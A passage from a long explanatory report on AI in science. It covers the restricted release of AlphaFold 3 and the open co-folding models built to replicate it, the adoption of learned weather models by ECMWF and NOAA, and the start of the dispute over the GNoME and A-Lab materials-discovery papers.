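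If the missing structures turn out to be valuable, funders could pay for them directly, through grants, prizes or contracts with the companies that train the models. The Protein Structure Initiative, a US programme that ran from 2000 to 2017, is a precedent. It chose many of its targets from large protein families in which nobody had solved a structure. The work was slow and expensive. Fewer than 3 per cent of the selected proteins ended up in the archive, and each structure cost roughly $66,000 to $138,000. But those structures were available when DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2.

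## AlphaFold 3: restricted access and the effort to rebuild the model

Google DeepMind gave AlphaFold 2 away but kept much tighter control of its successor, AlphaFold 3, which it announced in May 2024. AlphaFold 3 predicts the shapes of proteins and how they fit together with other molecules, including DNA, RNA, metal ions and the small molecules used in many drugs. Biologists call this *co-folding*, and call a small molecule that attaches to a protein a *ligand*. Most drugs work by attaching to a protein, so drug companies had an obvious use for the program. One of them, DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs, had helped develop it.

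*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes a network with two main stages. The first estimates how the units in each pair within a molecular complex relate to each other. A unit is usually an amino acid or a letter of DNA or RNA, but for a ligand it is a single atom. The second stage, called *diffusion*, starts with the atoms in random positions and removes the randomness step by step until a structure remains. Because this stage works directly with atoms, it can handle almost any chemical without special rules for each kind.

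The main test for drugs was PoseBusters, a set of 428 protein structures with ligands attached. A prediction counts as correct if the ligand's atoms are typically less than two ångströms (0.2 nanometres) from their true positions. AlphaFold 3 easily beat Vina, a standard program for fitting ligands to proteins, even though only Vina was given the solved protein structure. But in 4.4 per cent of AlphaFold 3's PoseBusters predictions, part of the molecule was a mirror image of the correct form. The model also sometimes predicted structure in parts of a protein that have none, and it needed many attempts to reach its best predictions for antibodies, which were still improving after 1,000 attempts at the same complex.

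### The release and the protest

The paper in *Nature* came with pseudocode, which sets out a program's steps but can't be run. Outsiders could use the model only through a website, for non-commercial work, and were limited to ten predictions a day. They also had to choose ligands from a fixed list, so they couldn't test a new drug molecule. Isomorphic Labs had the full model and could use it commercially.

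Ten scientists, including Wankowicz and Beltrao, protested in a letter to *Nature*, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, that readers could not check the AlphaFold 3 paper's claims on a large scale or build on the work. They expected that turning the pseudocode into a working program would take "months of effort", and doubted that anyone could fully check the result against the original. One of the ten, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper for the journal and had repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. By the end of May, more than 1,000 people had signed the letter, according to the trade magazine GEN.

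*Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, defended the decision in a statement to Retraction Watch, reported in *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability*. She said the journal allows exceptions to its rules on sharing code, considers biosecurity among other things, and asks for alternatives such as pseudocode. In an editorial later that month, the editors added that they thought it important to work with private companies because they fund most of the world's research and much of it never appears in a journal.

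DeepMind raised the daily limit to 20 and promised to release the model for academic use within six months. On 11 November 2024 it published the code for running AlphaFold 3 and began accepting requests for the weights. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024) lists universities, non-profit institutes, journalists and government bodies among those who qualify. The terms in Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* request form forbid them to use the model or its output commercially, pass the weights to another organisation, or train a similar model on the output.

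These limits still applied in November 2026. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026) compares AlphaFold 3's results on different kinds of computer chip. Its inputs and outputs are public, but anyone who wants to repeat the comparison has to get the weights from DeepMind.

### What a team needs to rebuild the model

A team that wants its own version of AlphaFold 3 starts by writing the code. DeepMind's pseudocode described the network, and the paper's supplement gave many of the training settings.

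The team then needs training data. For AlphaFold 3, DeepMind started with public data, chiefly experimental structures from the Protein Data Bank. It then lined up each protein's related sequences for the model to compare, and added tens of millions of AlphaFold 2's most confident predictions as extra training examples. It released neither the alignments nor the predictions. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* reports that the OpenFold team, which had already rebuilt AlphaFold 2, had to generate about 100 times as much data for the new model. Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University, a co-founder of OpenFold, put the cost at around $15 million.

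Training is harder to copy from a description. Abramson and colleagues found that some of the model's abilities peaked early, then declined while others were still improving, so they adjusted how often each kind of example appeared in training. Anyone rebuilding the model has to find a similar balance. AlQuraishi told Understanding AI that OpenFold had largely matched AlphaFold 2 on its first training run, but that the successor was more "finicky" and needed "nursing".

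The computing for training can cost much less than the data. OpenDDE, an open co-folding model that Aureka AI Research released in July 2026, is a useful example because its developers reported their hardware. Hua, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine*, used 400 graphics processors for six weeks and 64 newer ones for another week:

400 × 24 × 42 + 64 × 24 × 7 ≈ 414,000 processor-hours.

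At an assumed $2 an hour, that is about $830,000. They kept costs down partly by using training data that OpenFold and others had already published.

DeepMind had therefore withheld the working code, the processed data and the weights, but not the design or the raw data. A group with good engineers and several million dollars could replace everything that was missing, but most university laboratories could not.

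### Five replication models

Baidu, the Chinese internet company, responded first. In August 2024, its researchers published *Technical Report of HelixFold3 for Biomolecular Structure Prediction*, explaining that they were building the model because AlphaFold 3 was not open. They reported accuracy similar to AlphaFold 3's for common ligands, nucleic acids and proteins. But Baidu released HelixFold3 for academic research only, so it was of little use to drug companies.

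The start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1 in September 2024. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, also released a model, Protenix, within months of the AlphaFold 3 paper. Both companies followed the training details DeepMind had published.

A laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published Boltz-1 on 20 November 2024 and allowed commercial use. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026), a review, traces Boltz-1 directly to the AlphaFold 3 dispute. The dates support this, because DeepMind had released AlphaFold 3's weights only nine days earlier, so the MIT group must have done nearly all of its work while the model was closed. The review also concludes that AlphaFold 3 still predicts protein structures better than the Boltz models.

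OpenFold took longer and released a preview of OpenFold3 in October 2025. (The team skipped OpenFold2 so that its version numbers would match DeepMind's.) OpenFold (2025) still listed "full parity on all modalities with AlphaFold3" as future work. Tamarind Bio, which runs such models for customers, said in *OpenFold3 and The Future of Protein Folding* that the preview matched or beat AlphaFold 3 on RNA but was slightly behind on ordinary proteins. In March 2026 the OpenFold Consortium published an improved version with its training data and code. It described the model as competitive with AlphaFold 3 on most tasks but said that antibodies needed more work.

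Antibodies are immune proteins that attach to a target, called an antigen, and many modern drugs are antibodies. Hua and colleagues tested several open models on a set of 164 recently solved antibody–antigen complexes called 2026ARK-AB. The last column of the table gives the percentage of antibody–antigen contacts that each model predicted acceptably.

| Model | Builder | First release | Licence | Score on 2026ARK-AB |
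|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelixFold3 | Baidu | August 2024 | Non-commercial | Not tested |
| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery | September 2024 | Apache 2.0 | 16.7 |
| Protenix | ByteDance | 2024 | Apache 2.0 | 50.0 (Protenix-v1) |
| Boltz-1 | MIT | November 2024 | MIT | 25.0 |
| OpenFold3 | OpenFold Consortium | October 2025 | Apache 2.0 | 21.9 |

Models that are nearly equal on ordinary proteins can thus differ threefold on antibodies. In a separate test by Isomorphic Labs (2026) on 334 unfamiliar antibody–antigen cases, the company's newest system made high-quality predictions 2.3 times as often as AlphaFold 3 and 19.8 times as often as Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1. This implies that AlphaFold 3 succeeded about 8.6 times as often as Boltz-2. Isomorphic competes with Boltz and chose the test, but the gap is too large to dismiss, and it means that open models still had not matched AlphaFold 3 on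 every task 21 months after its paper.

Developers have since moved beyond copying AlphaFold 3. Boltz-2, released in June 2025, also predicts how strongly a drug will bind to a protein, which AlphaFold 3 does not. *SeedFold* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presented another model from ByteDance, and a second version of Protenix followed in April 2026. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) reported the release of ESMFold2, an open-source model that scored 51 per cent on the antibody test above. In August 2026 the OpenBind project released a fully open model, OpenBind-0, and 717 new structures of proteins with ligands attached (Colbert, 2026, *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery*).

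Some teams would have built co-folding models whatever DeepMind did. Baker's group in Washington published its own, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, before AlphaFold 3 came out, and OpenFold had rebuilt AlphaFold 2 even though that model was freely available. DeepMind's restrictions probably led more teams to build co-folding models, and to do so sooner, and they gave those teams a reason to permit commercial use.

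### Why drug companies paid for an open model

Drug companies began funding OpenFold, a free software project, in June 2022, two years before AlphaFold 3. DeepMind had first released AlphaFold 2 for non-commercial use only and relaxed the terms later, so the companies had already seen that they might lose access to a tool they needed. The restriction returned with AlphaFold 3, which they could use commercially only through a deal with Isomorphic Labs, a company that develops its own drugs.

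By December 2025 OpenFold had used roughly $17 million of computing, according to its business manager, Mallory Tollefson. Understanding AI compares this with the cost of a commercial licence. Split among 37 members, the $17 million comes to about $460,000 each, a small sum for a large drug company. The cost to members may be lower, since other donors provided some of the computing.

Members can vote on research priorities and use new models before the public. In December 2025, for example, they tested AQAffinity, an addition to OpenFold3 that predicts binding strength, and SandboxAQ (2026) released it publicly the next month. They also get the training code, which lets them adapt the model to their own molecules. The academics get computing time, money to hire software engineers, and advice on which tests resemble real drug projects.

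The arrangement works because members compete mostly over drugs, not over the software used to find them. A company that pays for OpenFold also helps its rivals, but it would probably lose more by depending on a supplier that is itself a rival. Some members also work with such a supplier. Johnson & Johnson, which belongs to the consortium according to NVIDIA, has a drug-development deal with Isomorphic.

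### Training on private structures

Open models share a weakness because few public structures show a protein with a drug-like molecule attached. Robin Röhm, who runs the Berlin company Apheris, told Science News that only about 2 per cent do (*The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*). Drug companies have thousands more such structures in their private archives.

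In 2025 five companies agreed to train OpenFold3 on these archives without showing them to one another. pharmaphorum's *Three more pharmas join OpenFold3 AI consortium* names AbbVie, Johnson & Johnson, Bristol Myers Squibb, Takeda and Astex. They use *federated training*, in which each company keeps its data on its own computers and trains a copy of OpenFold3 there. Apheris then combines the trained copies into one model.

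In the simplest version, the organiser averages each parameter, weighted by the amount of data behind it. Suppose one company has 4,000 examples and its copy ends up with a value of 0.2 for a parameter, while another has 8,000 examples and ends up with 0.5. The combined value is (4,000 × 0.2 + 8,000 × 0.5) ÷ 12,000 = 0.4. Real systems repeat this many times and may add further protection, because a trained model can reveal something about its data.

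Röhm expected each company to contribute 4,000 to 8,000 pairs of proteins and drug-like molecules, or 20,000 to 40,000 in total. If OpenFold3's public training set holds about 300,000 structures, as Drug Discovery Online (2025) reports, the most relevant 2 per cent is about 6,000. The private archives could therefore increase the most relevant data several times over, although many of the structures may be near-duplicates from the same drug projects.

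Understanding AI reported that the work was still under way and that only the companies that supplied data would get the finished model. OpenFold's licence allows this, so an open model can become the basis of a closed one. The companies that already had the best data will benefit most. OpenBind instead publishes new structures for everyone, but its first 717 are few compared with what the companies hold.

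### Isomorphic's closed successor

On 10 February 2026 Isomorphic Labs announced its Drug Design Engine, IsoDDE, and kept it for itself and its partners. The company reported that IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest part of Runs N' Poses, a test that uses ligands and binding sites unlike those in the training data. It also reported that the system could predict binding strength better than slow physics-based simulations and could find places on a protein where a drug might attach.

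Isomorphic released a 27-page report on IsoDDE that explained very little about the method. In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, AlQuraishi called IsoDDE a major advance but said "we know nothing of the details". He thought its results on unfamiliar molecules suggested that the method used a new idea. Others wondered whether Isomorphic had simply gained access to private structures. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2, called IsoDDE "a new baseline to match" and doubted that private data were essential, because his own team was still making progress with public data.

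This disagreement affects what rivals should do next. If Corso is right, better methods may be enough. If private data made the difference, open developers need something like the federated project. The AlphaFold 3 paper described both the method and the data, but this time developers know only that the result is possible, and they have to take most of that on trust.

OpenDDE appeared five months later. Its name echoes IsoDDE's, and Hua and colleagues present it as the first model under an open Apache licence to reach "IsoDDE-level" accuracy. They also complain that the most capable system is closed. They needed about 12 weeks to process the data and train the model, so they could have started after Isomorphic's announcement. But they don't say when or why they began, and they built on Protenix and OpenFold3, which were already available. IsoDDE clearly gave them a target and a way to present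 the work, but they might have done similar work without it.

The claim to have matched IsoDDE also needs some qualification, since it holds for at most part of what IsoDDE can do. OpenDDE predicted 66.4 per cent of the antibody contacts in the test above, well ahead of the other open models, but Hua and colleagues write elsewhere in their paper that it still trails IsoDDE. They concentrated on proteins that bind to other proteins and do not claim that OpenDDE is good at fitting small-molecule drugs, the task on which IsoDDE had most impressed AlQuraishi.

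### Was it right to withhold the model?

DeepMind restricted access mainly for commercial reasons. According to *Why AlphaFold 3 needs to be open source* (Johnson, 2024), Pushmeet Kohli, DeepMind's head of AI science, said it had to balance access for scientists against Isomorphic's ability to "pursue commercial drug discovery". In May 2026 Isomorphic raised $2.1 billion, partly to develop IsoDDE (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). If Isomorphic had expected to give its models away, investors might have offered less, and it might have built less.

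Critics objected that DeepMind got the credit of a peer-reviewed paper while withholding the code, on terms that *Nature* wouldn't normally offer to a university. Few of them denied that a company may keep a product secret. Anshul Kundaje of Stanford University called the paper "an advertisement". Johnson thought DeepMind should have posted the paper only as a preprint until it was ready to share the code.

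*Nature*'s editors feared that companies would publish less if journals insisted on code, and IsoDDE is some evidence that they were right. Outsiders learned almost nothing about its method from what Isomorphic published on its own, whereas the AlphaFold 3 paper contained enough detail for several teams to rebuild the model. But the editors could probably have asked for more. Within weeks of the protest, DeepMind agreed to release the code and weights, so it can't have thought that academic access would ruin Isomorphic's business.

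The biosecurity argument for restricting access is weaker. Skipper mentioned biosecurity as something the journal considers, but DeepMind did not give it as a reason. DeepMind's John Jumper reportedly said the company had consulted more than 50 experts and concluded the benefits far outweighed the added risk. Restricting the program while publishing the pseudocode was also a poor way to keep it from a capable, well-funded group, as Baidu showed within four months. The restriction may have stopped people with fewer resources, but only until they could download Boltz-1. A developer worried about misuse would do better to remove the dangerous capability or data, as some builders of genome models later tried.

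The critics had the better case on reproducibility. Neither Dunbrack nor readers could run the model on new drug molecules, although its accuracy with drugs was one of the paper's main claims. The free website was useful to biologists studying a few proteins, but not to researchers testing where the model fails, which takes thousands of predictions. The November release fixed most of these problems for academics. Companies still can't run AlphaFold 3 on their own drug projects, where its failures would matter most.

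The cost of the duplicated work is uncertain because few of the teams have published their spending, but a rough estimate can be made from OpenFold's figures. If each team spent $15 million on processing the data and $2 million on everything else, five teams working alone would spend $85 million in total. If the first team shared its data with the others, the total would be $25 million. The real total is probably well below $85 million, since the faster teams are unlikely to have built such large datasets. The estimate also leaves out salaries and the value of whatever else the engineers might have done.

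If DeepMind had released everything in May 2024, most of that spending would have been unnecessary, and companies would have had the model at least four months earlier. But they might not have had OpenFold3's public training data, or as many teams able to improve on the original. The money also bought some protection against future changes to the terms. Drug companies can afford that protection, and it was probably a good deal for them. University laboratories that spent months rebuilding an existing program have more reason to complain, even though they now have several open models to choose from.

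## Weather forecasting: public services adopt the labs' methods

Most weather forecasting is a public service. Governments pay for the satellites, the supercomputers and many of the scientists, and until 2022 the leading global forecasts came from their agencies. Technology companies then published AI models that forecast about as well with a tiny fraction of the computing. By the end of 2025, two of the most important agencies were running their own AI models every day, using the companies' published designs: the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which works for 35 countries, and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the parent of the US weather service.

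### Calculating the weather and learning it

A conventional forecast starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. Measurements from satellites, weather stations, aircraft and ships leave gaps, so agencies combine them with a forecast from a few hours earlier. This step, called *data assimilation*, produces the *analysis*, which gives the wind, temperature, humidity and pressure at every point on a three-dimensional grid. ECMWF uses around 60 million observations for each analysis (ECMWF, 2025). A supercomputer then applies the laws of physics to calculate how the air at each point will change over the next few minutes, and repeats the calculation until the forecast reaches ten or fifteen days ahead.

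Small errors in the analysis grow, so agencies also run an *ensemble*, a set of perhaps 50 forecasts that start from slightly different conditions. If 40 of them predict a storm in Lisbon, forecasters can put the chance at about 80 per cent.

A learned model leaves out the physical equations. Chantry (2023), in *AI models at ECMWF*, sets out the basic recipe. Let x(t) be the state of the atmosphere at time t in a historical record. A neural network F takes x(t) and predicts the state six hours later, and its developers adjust its parameters to reduce the squared error

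[x(t + 6 hours) − F(x(t))]².

They repeat this with randomly chosen moments until they have gone through the record about 100 times. To forecast ten days ahead, the finished model predicts the next six hours, then makes 39 more six-hour predictions, each starting from the one before.

ERA5, a free dataset that ECMWF produced for the European Union's climate service, made this possible. ECMWF ran decades of old observations through a single version of its data assimilation system, so that changes in the system would not look like changes in the weather. The computing alone cost about $7.4 million, according to Chantry. In *Machine learning is revolutionizing weather forecasting*, Dueben, Bauer and colleagues (2026) consider open datasets like this an important reason the new models succeeded so quickly. Biologists' public archive of protein structures similarly helped AlphaFold 2 succeed.

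### The comparisons that persuaded forecasters

ECMWF's own scientists had the idea early. In 2018, Peter Dueben and Peter Bauer used ERA5 to predict a single quantity on a very coarse grid, with points about 500 km apart. In 2020, a test called WeatherBench gave everyone the same data and scoring methods.

*Forecasting Global Weather with Graph Neural Networks* (Keisler, February 2022) presented a model that did about as well as the US and European physics models on a one-degree grid, with points roughly 110 km apart. Companies soon moved to grids four times finer. Nvidia built FourCastNet, Huawei announced Pangu-Weather in November 2022, and Google DeepMind announced GraphCast in December. *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) reported that the model could forecast ten days ahead in under a minute, and that it beat the best physics model on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures.

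Forecasters still had reason for caution, because Keisler had started his forecasts from ERA5, which isn't ready in time for a real forecast. ECMWF staff addressed this in *The rise of data-driven weather forecasting* (2023) by starting Pangu-Weather and their own physics model from the same conditions. Pangu-Weather was highly competitive, although its forecasts were too smooth, grew more biased with time and were poor at predicting the strength of tropical cyclones. ECMWF also published daily forecasts from the three companies' models on its website, so any forecaster could check them against the weather. Chantry estimated that running a forecast cost about $90 with the physics model and less than a cent with Pangu-Weather.

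The smoothness comes partly from training the model to minimise squared error. Suppose a storm will bring winds of 50 metres per second to either town A or town B, with equal odds, while the other town has winds of 10. A forecast that puts the storm at A has an error of 0 if it is right and 40² + 40² = 3,200 if it is wrong, or 1,600 on average. A forecast of 30 for both towns has an error of 20² + 20² = 800 either way. Training therefore favours the second forecast, even though neither town will have winds of 30 and the forecast misses the dangerous winds of 50.

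### ECMWF builds its own model

ECMWF began a new machine-learning project in summer 2023 and launched an early version of its own model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), on 13 October (ECMWF, 2023). In *The AIFS is launched*, Rabier, the centre's director-general, wrote that it had decided to do so "in the wake of several companies' initiatives", and named FourCastNet, Pangu-Weather and GraphCast.

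This is unusually direct evidence that the companies' results changed ECMWF's research agenda, but ECMWF would probably have built something similar eventually. Its scientists had worked on the idea since 2018, and Chantry described part of the project as an "enhanced and accelerated" version of its machine-learning roadmap. The companies' results seem mainly to have made the work bigger and brought it forward. Chantry estimated the staffing at about 15 full-time posts, with skills from across the centre, and expected "hard decisions on slowing development in some areas".

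ECMWF also took the design from outside, following Keisler and GraphCast in using a graph neural network, which passes information between neighbouring points on any kind of grid. This let the centre keep its usual grid, whose points are spread almost evenly over the globe instead of crowding together near the poles.

The first AIFS used a one-degree grid, and a quarter-degree version replaced it in January 2024. The model became operational in February 2025, with round-the-clock support from ECMWF, and an ensemble version followed in July. Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025* reports that AIFS's errors were typically 5 to 15 per cent lower than those of the physics model in forecasts several days ahead. For rain, the improvement amounted to half a day to a day of extra warning. AIFS was also much better at predicting where tropical cyclones would go, but it underestimated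 their strength. ECMWF was still improving the physics model too, and its November 2024 upgrade brought the largest gain in ensemble scores for the upper air since 2011.

### NOAA adapts GraphCast

NOAA took a shorter route, starting with the weights that DeepMind had published for GraphCast. It then *fine-tuned* the model, or trained it further, on its own analyses. In *GFS-Powered Machine Learning Weather Prediction*, Tabas, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with training the same design from scratch. Frolov, Wang and colleagues report in *NOAA’s Project EAGLE to Accelerate AI Weather Prediction Advances* that both versions predicted the paths of Atlantic cyclones better than NOAA's physics model, the Global Forecast System (GFS). Both also made the storms too weak, though the version trained from scratch was less biased.

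In December 2025 NOAA put three AI-driven forecasting systems into operation. insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) gives their computing figures, and ECMWF gives the energy figures for its own.

| System | Agency | Operational from | What it produces | Cost compared with the physics version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS Single | ECMWF | 25 February 2025 | One forecast | About 1/1,000 of the energy |
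| AIFS ENS | ECMWF | 1 July 2025 | 51 forecasts | About 1/1,000 of the energy |
| AIGFS | NOAA | December 2025 | One forecast | 0.3% of the computing |
| AIGEFS | NOAA | December 2025 | 31 forecasts | 9% of the computing |
| HGEFS | NOAA | December 2025 | The 31 AIGEFS forecasts and 31 from physics | Needs both ensembles |

These figures leave out the cost of training. The hybrid, HGEFS, did better on most measures than either the physics ensemble or the AI ensemble alone. This is probably because the two kinds of model make different mistakes, which partly cancel out when forecasters combine the models. If so, NOAA has good reason to keep paying for the physics ensemble even where the AI one is more accurate.

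NOAA has published conflicting accounts of how well the first version of AIGFS predicts the intensity of tropical cyclones. The December release said it was worse than GFS, whereas NOAA's *Change Log* calls it comparable and attributes this to a new way of scoring errors during training. The release is probably right, because the National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-68* (2026) lists that kind of scoring among the changes in version 1.1, which arrived on 27 July 2026. The notice also says version 1.1 should improve rain forecasts and reduce blurring.

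### Storm strength and rare extremes

Coarse grids are another reason learned models underestimate extremes. AIFS has grid points about 31 km apart, compared with 9 km for ECMWF's physics model, so heavy rain on one mountainside gets averaged with lighter rain nearby. In April 2025, Storm Hans dropped up to 446 mm of rain in 24 hours on the southern Alps. Both of ECMWF's ensembles underestimated the peak, and ECMWF found that the AI ensemble seemed to underestimate it more.

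AI models may also be less reliable for record-breaking weather, because their training data contain no examples of it. A physics model can at least apply the same equations to conditions nobody has seen before. Hurricane Melissa, which hit Jamaica in 2025 with sustained winds of around 185 miles per hour, was a partial test, since it was near the edge of the historical record rather than far beyond it. According to WLRN's *How AI technology is impacting hurricane forecasting* (2026), the US National Hurricane Center said AI models had identified the storm's likely track and intensity earlier than some traditional guidance, but warned against judging them on one storm.

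Learned models can avoid making storms too weak. DeepMind trained WeatherNext Cyclones on a database of past cyclones as well as on global analyses. According to the abstract of its *Nature* paper, reprinted in Human Progress' *AI extends lead time for global tropical cyclone forecasts*, the model gave an average of a day or more of extra lead time on the track, strength and size of storms from 2023 to 2025, using much coarser inputs than regional hurricane models do. This suggests that the choice of training data and scoring matters as much as grid resolution, and that public agencies may be able to stop underestimating storm strength without using a much finer grid.

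The hurricane centre began using AI models in late June 2025. Jacobs (2025), in *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season*, reported preliminary figures for 13 Atlantic storms that year, in which DeepMind's model had an average five-day position error of 165 nautical miles, compared with 360 for the US model, GFS. The gap is partly due to GFS being a weak baseline. The comparison left out ECMWF's physics model, which has historically been about as accurate as the hurricane centre's official forecasts or slightly better. But DeepMind's model also beat the official forecasts, and Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reported that it was doing so again in September 2026.

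In 2026 the hurricane centre added DeepMind's model to some of the averages it uses to combine several forecasts. Dan Brown of the centre still sees a need for experienced forecasters, because individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next (The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026)).

### Why the agencies could absorb the results

Public agencies owned the data on which the companies had trained their models, and had staff who could prepare it, check forecasts and build ensembles. They lacked experience with large neural networks, but the companies' papers and code made up for much of that. Because DeepMind had released GraphCast's weights openly, NOAA could adapt that model instead of developing a new one. *Efficient fine-tuning of 37-level GraphCast with the Canadian global deterministic analysis* (2024) describes the same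 approach with Canadian data.

Forecasts were also easy to check, because they could be compared with the actual weather every day and forecasters already agreed on how to score them. ECMWF's first published test of AIFS used the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, a standard measure of large-scale weather patterns. *WeatherBench 2* (2023) scored learned and physics models on the same tests. People could check claims about a model on a public web page, which would have taken months in another science.

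Public weather services also had little to lose by adopting the labs' methods. When Google predicts a hurricane well, a public service loses no revenue and can issue a better warning, whereas a drug company that uses a rival's software may lose sales to that rival. This is consistent with research on industrial spillovers, which finds that firms gain most from others' research when they use similar technology but sell different products. ECMWF does care about its lead over other centres, but mostly as a measure of whether it is doing its job.

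The agencies cooperated for similar reasons. In 2024 ECMWF and 17 national weather services began a joint machine-learning project, led by the Norwegian and Swiss services. ECMWF's *Building shared foundations for machine-learned weather prediction* explains that the partners divide the work and share ECMWF's graphics processors. They also use the same open-source software, Anemoi, to prepare data and to train and run models. NOAA expects to build future models on Anemoi too, so software developed in Europe in response to American and Chinese companies may become part of the American forecasting system.

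### What learned models still need

AIFS needs an analysis from the physics model to start a forecast. When ECMWF tested the first AIFS ensemble with analyses from the next version of the physics model, the ensemble's forecasts got worse. ECMWF therefore had to retrain AIFS and upgrade both systems on the same day, 12 May 2026. Company models also depend on analyses. Cheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) found in *The Compatibility between the Pangu Weather Forecasting Model and Meteorological Operational Data* that Pangu-Weather could start from several agencies' analyses and that its forecasts improved when the analysis did.

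AI weather models are trained largely on data from physics models. Jacobs reports in *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power* that Daryl Kleist of NOAA attributes "much of the gain in skill" to this. Dueben and colleagues say that the initial surge in global scores is starting to slow, and that the pace of AI development is tied to the gradual improvement of the traditional models it relies on. A government that cut its physics research because AI forecasts were cheaper might not notice any harm for several years.

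ECMWF is testing a way to remove part of this dependence. Its *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a prototype, AI-DOP, that learns from observations alone. It processes the last 30 hours of measurements in six-hour steps and can produce a forecast within minutes of the latest measurements arriving. So far it uses only some of the available observations, and it has to cope with faulty or missing readings that data assimilation would normally handle. Even if it succeeds, somebody will still have to pay for the satellites, balloons and weather stations that supply the observations.

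The agencies also depend on companies in new ways. Huawei allows only non-commercial use of Pangu-Weather. The hurricane centre has an agreement to work with Google on the successor to its current model, which gives the centre some influence over the design but less control than NOAA has over its adapted GraphCast. Dueben and colleagues also worry about software, because large technology companies drive the development of PyTorch and JAX, the main tools for building neural networks. They expect some valuable observations to stay in private hands too. None of this has cut off an agency's forecasts, and European services can run AIFS themselves as an alternative.

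### What agencies stopped, kept and started

When ECMWF upgraded AIFS in May 2026, it stopped running GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FourCastNet and Microsoft's Aurora. It had run the company models as experiments, and it now had its own system to maintain. It has kept its physics model, which still provides finer detail and covers the interaction of air, ocean and land. NOAA has kept its physics models too.

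The savings are therefore still mostly theoretical. On Chantry's figures, the computing for ERA5 cost $7.4 million, as much as about 82,000 physics forecasts at $90 each. An AI ensemble of 51 forecasts, run four times a day, would save that much in about 13 months if it replaced a physics ensemble of the same size and cost per forecast. While ECMWF runs both, the AI ensemble is an extra expense, though a small one compared with the physics model.

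The National Weather Service scheduled several older regional models, including the North American Mesoscale system, to end on 6 October 2026 (*Service Change Notice 26-47*, 2026). The closures look like an ordinary replacement of old models rather than a result of AI, because the service planned to start the Rapid Refresh Forecast System, a new regional physics model, on the same day.

Weather services have added AI research faster than they have cut back older research. Besides the joint European project, there is NOAA's Project EAGLE, set up to test AI models from its own laboratories, universities and companies against the scores it already trusts. ECMWF has added waves and snow cover to AIFS, and on 4 December 2026 *AIFS-SUBS* (Snell, 2026) announced experimental AI forecasts up to six weeks ahead.

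## Materials discovery: disputed results that still drew money and people

Chemists can spend weeks trying to make a single crystal predicted by AI and then disagree about what they have made, whereas forecasters find out within days whether an AI weather model was right. On 29 November 2023, *Nature* published two papers that led to a long dispute of this kind. One presented GNoME, a Google DeepMind AI system that had predicted 2.2 million crystal structures. The other described A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California that had reportedly made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Within five months, chemists had challenged the discoveries in both papers. Investors and governments still put large sums into AI for materials, and leading scientists from both projects co-founded start-ups.

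### What it means to predict that a crystal is stable

In a crystal, atoms repeat in a regular pattern. Researchers can estimate the energy of a pattern with *density functional theory* (DFT), a calculation method based on quantum mechanics. A compound is stable if it can't lower its energy by taking another structure or breaking up into other compounds. To test a candidate, researchers compare its energy with that of the lowest-energy mixture of known compounds that has the same elements in the same proportions. These lowest energies, plotted against composition, form a boundary called the *convex hull*. A candidate on or below the existing boundary counts as stable.

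Suppose that two invented elements, A and B, form the compounds A₃B and AB, with energies of −200 and −300 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom relative to the pure elements. Somebody proposes a new compound, A₂B. Six atoms of it could rearrange into four atoms of A₃B and two of AB, with an average energy of

[4 × (−200) + 2 × (−300)] ÷ 6 ≈ −233 meV per atom.

If DFT puts A₂B at −250 meV, it lies 17 meV below the hull and counts as stable. If DFT puts it at −220 meV, it lies 13 meV above the hull and would tend to break up, though it might last a very long time, as diamond does at room temperature.

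Margins this small are easy to get wrong. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) looked up 31 compounds that appear in more than one of three large databases. Fourteen of them were below the hull in one database and above it in another.

Even a correct calculation describes a perfectly ordered crystal at absolute zero. Chemists usually make such compounds in a furnace, where a different arrangement of atoms may form or the reaction may stop before it is complete. A crystal they do make may already be known or have no use. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, argue that a compound becomes a material only when it proves useful in some way.

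### The two papers

GNoME's developers generated candidates by swapping elements in known crystals and by random search. A neural network picked out those likely to be stable, DFT calculations checked them, and the results became training data for the next round. Axios' *An AI boost for developing new materials* (2023) reported that the crystals in the original training data had at most four elements, but that the system could also predict crystals with five or six. All 2.2 million structures were below the old hull, but many competed with one another, and about 380,000 remained stable once the hull included the new structures. DeepMind's paper called this an order-of-magnitude expansion in known stable materials, and noted that experimenters had independently made 736 of the crystals.

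A-Lab was meant to speed up the slower job of making such compounds. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues described it in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (2023). They took their targets from the Materials Project, a public database of calculated crystals, and used DeepMind's data only to cross-check stability. A-Lab therefore didn't test GNoME's new crystals, although the two were announced together.

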